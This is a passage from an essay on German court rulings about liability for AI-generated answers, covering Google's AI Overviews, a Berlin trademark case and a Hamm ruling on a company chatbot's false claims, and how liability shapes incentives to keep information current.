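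The judges thought Google was "certainly capable of verifying the content" of the Overview against its sources, in the English version given by PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. This is a duty to compare the answer with the pages behind it. The comparison would catch an engine that opens the museum's correct page and still gives the old time. Errors of that general kind make up most of the stale answers that researchers have measured, but the comparison would miss those from an engine that accurately repeats a guide nobody has corrected.

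A Berlin court was more lenient toward an Overview that kept to its sources. On 1 June 2026 it rejected a perfume maker's complaint that Google had used its trademarks in answers recommending cheaper imitations. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison of the two cases by the law firm SKW Schwarz, reports that each statement in the Berlin answer linked to a matching search result. The case concerned trademarks, not false statements, so it doesn't establish that copying an error is safe. SKW Schwarz thinks a sufficiently independent rewriting could make Google liable even without invented claims. Still, a lawyer advising an engine on reducing its risk would probably recommend staying close to the sources, even when they are out of date.

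Liability also depends on somebody suing, and few people will sue over the facts that need upkeep most. The Munich publishers had their reputation at stake. A visitor who finds the Louvre shut has lost an evening, and the museum won't know that it lost a ticket sale. A restaurant won't complain about an outdated hygiene rating that favours it. Lawsuits come from people who would correct harmful errors about themselves anyway, so they do little to keep information about closures, waiting times or the reliability of washing machines current.

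Legal complaints do give people more leverage over what AI Overviews say about them. In one case, publishers sent Google a lawyer's letter and an email on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints at that email address, so they used its online form, and on 24 February it asked for more information. The court didn't need to decide whether Google should have to check an Overview only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained twice. It rejected the idea that Google need act only on obvious violations. If higher courts agree, a restaurant that an Overview wrongly describes as closed might get an answer within days. Removing the offending text may not be enough, because the software could generate something similar the next day. By the time of the judgment, newer Overviews were warning users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

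The pressure on Google is modest for now, because the Munich order is a temporary injunction without damages, though each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. Google said in June that it would appeal. It told the news site The Decoder that the overwhelming majority of Overviews are accurate and that they reflect what is on the web, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). That defence is reasonable when an Overview repeats an outdated guide, but it doesn't excuse a claim the guide never made.

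The law is clearer for companies whose own chatbots give wrong answers about them. In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm held a cosmetic medicine business responsible for its chatbot, which had said its managing directors had specialist qualifications. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company's website had never made that claim. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with a Canadian decision from 2024. The company can still appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A consumer association has the staff and patience to sue, unlike a disappointed visitor. But this case was about a business misdescribing itself to customers, and an AI engine that gets a museum's hours wrong isn't advertising anything of its own.

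An engine's owner can also reduce the risk of being sued by having the engine answer less, without checking any facts. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects engines to stop naming businesses they can't identify with confidence. That would hurt small firms with common names, whose customers would hear about a competitor instead. But if a closing time is doubtful, an engine that showed only the museum's link would do the user no harm, and the museum's website would get the visit.
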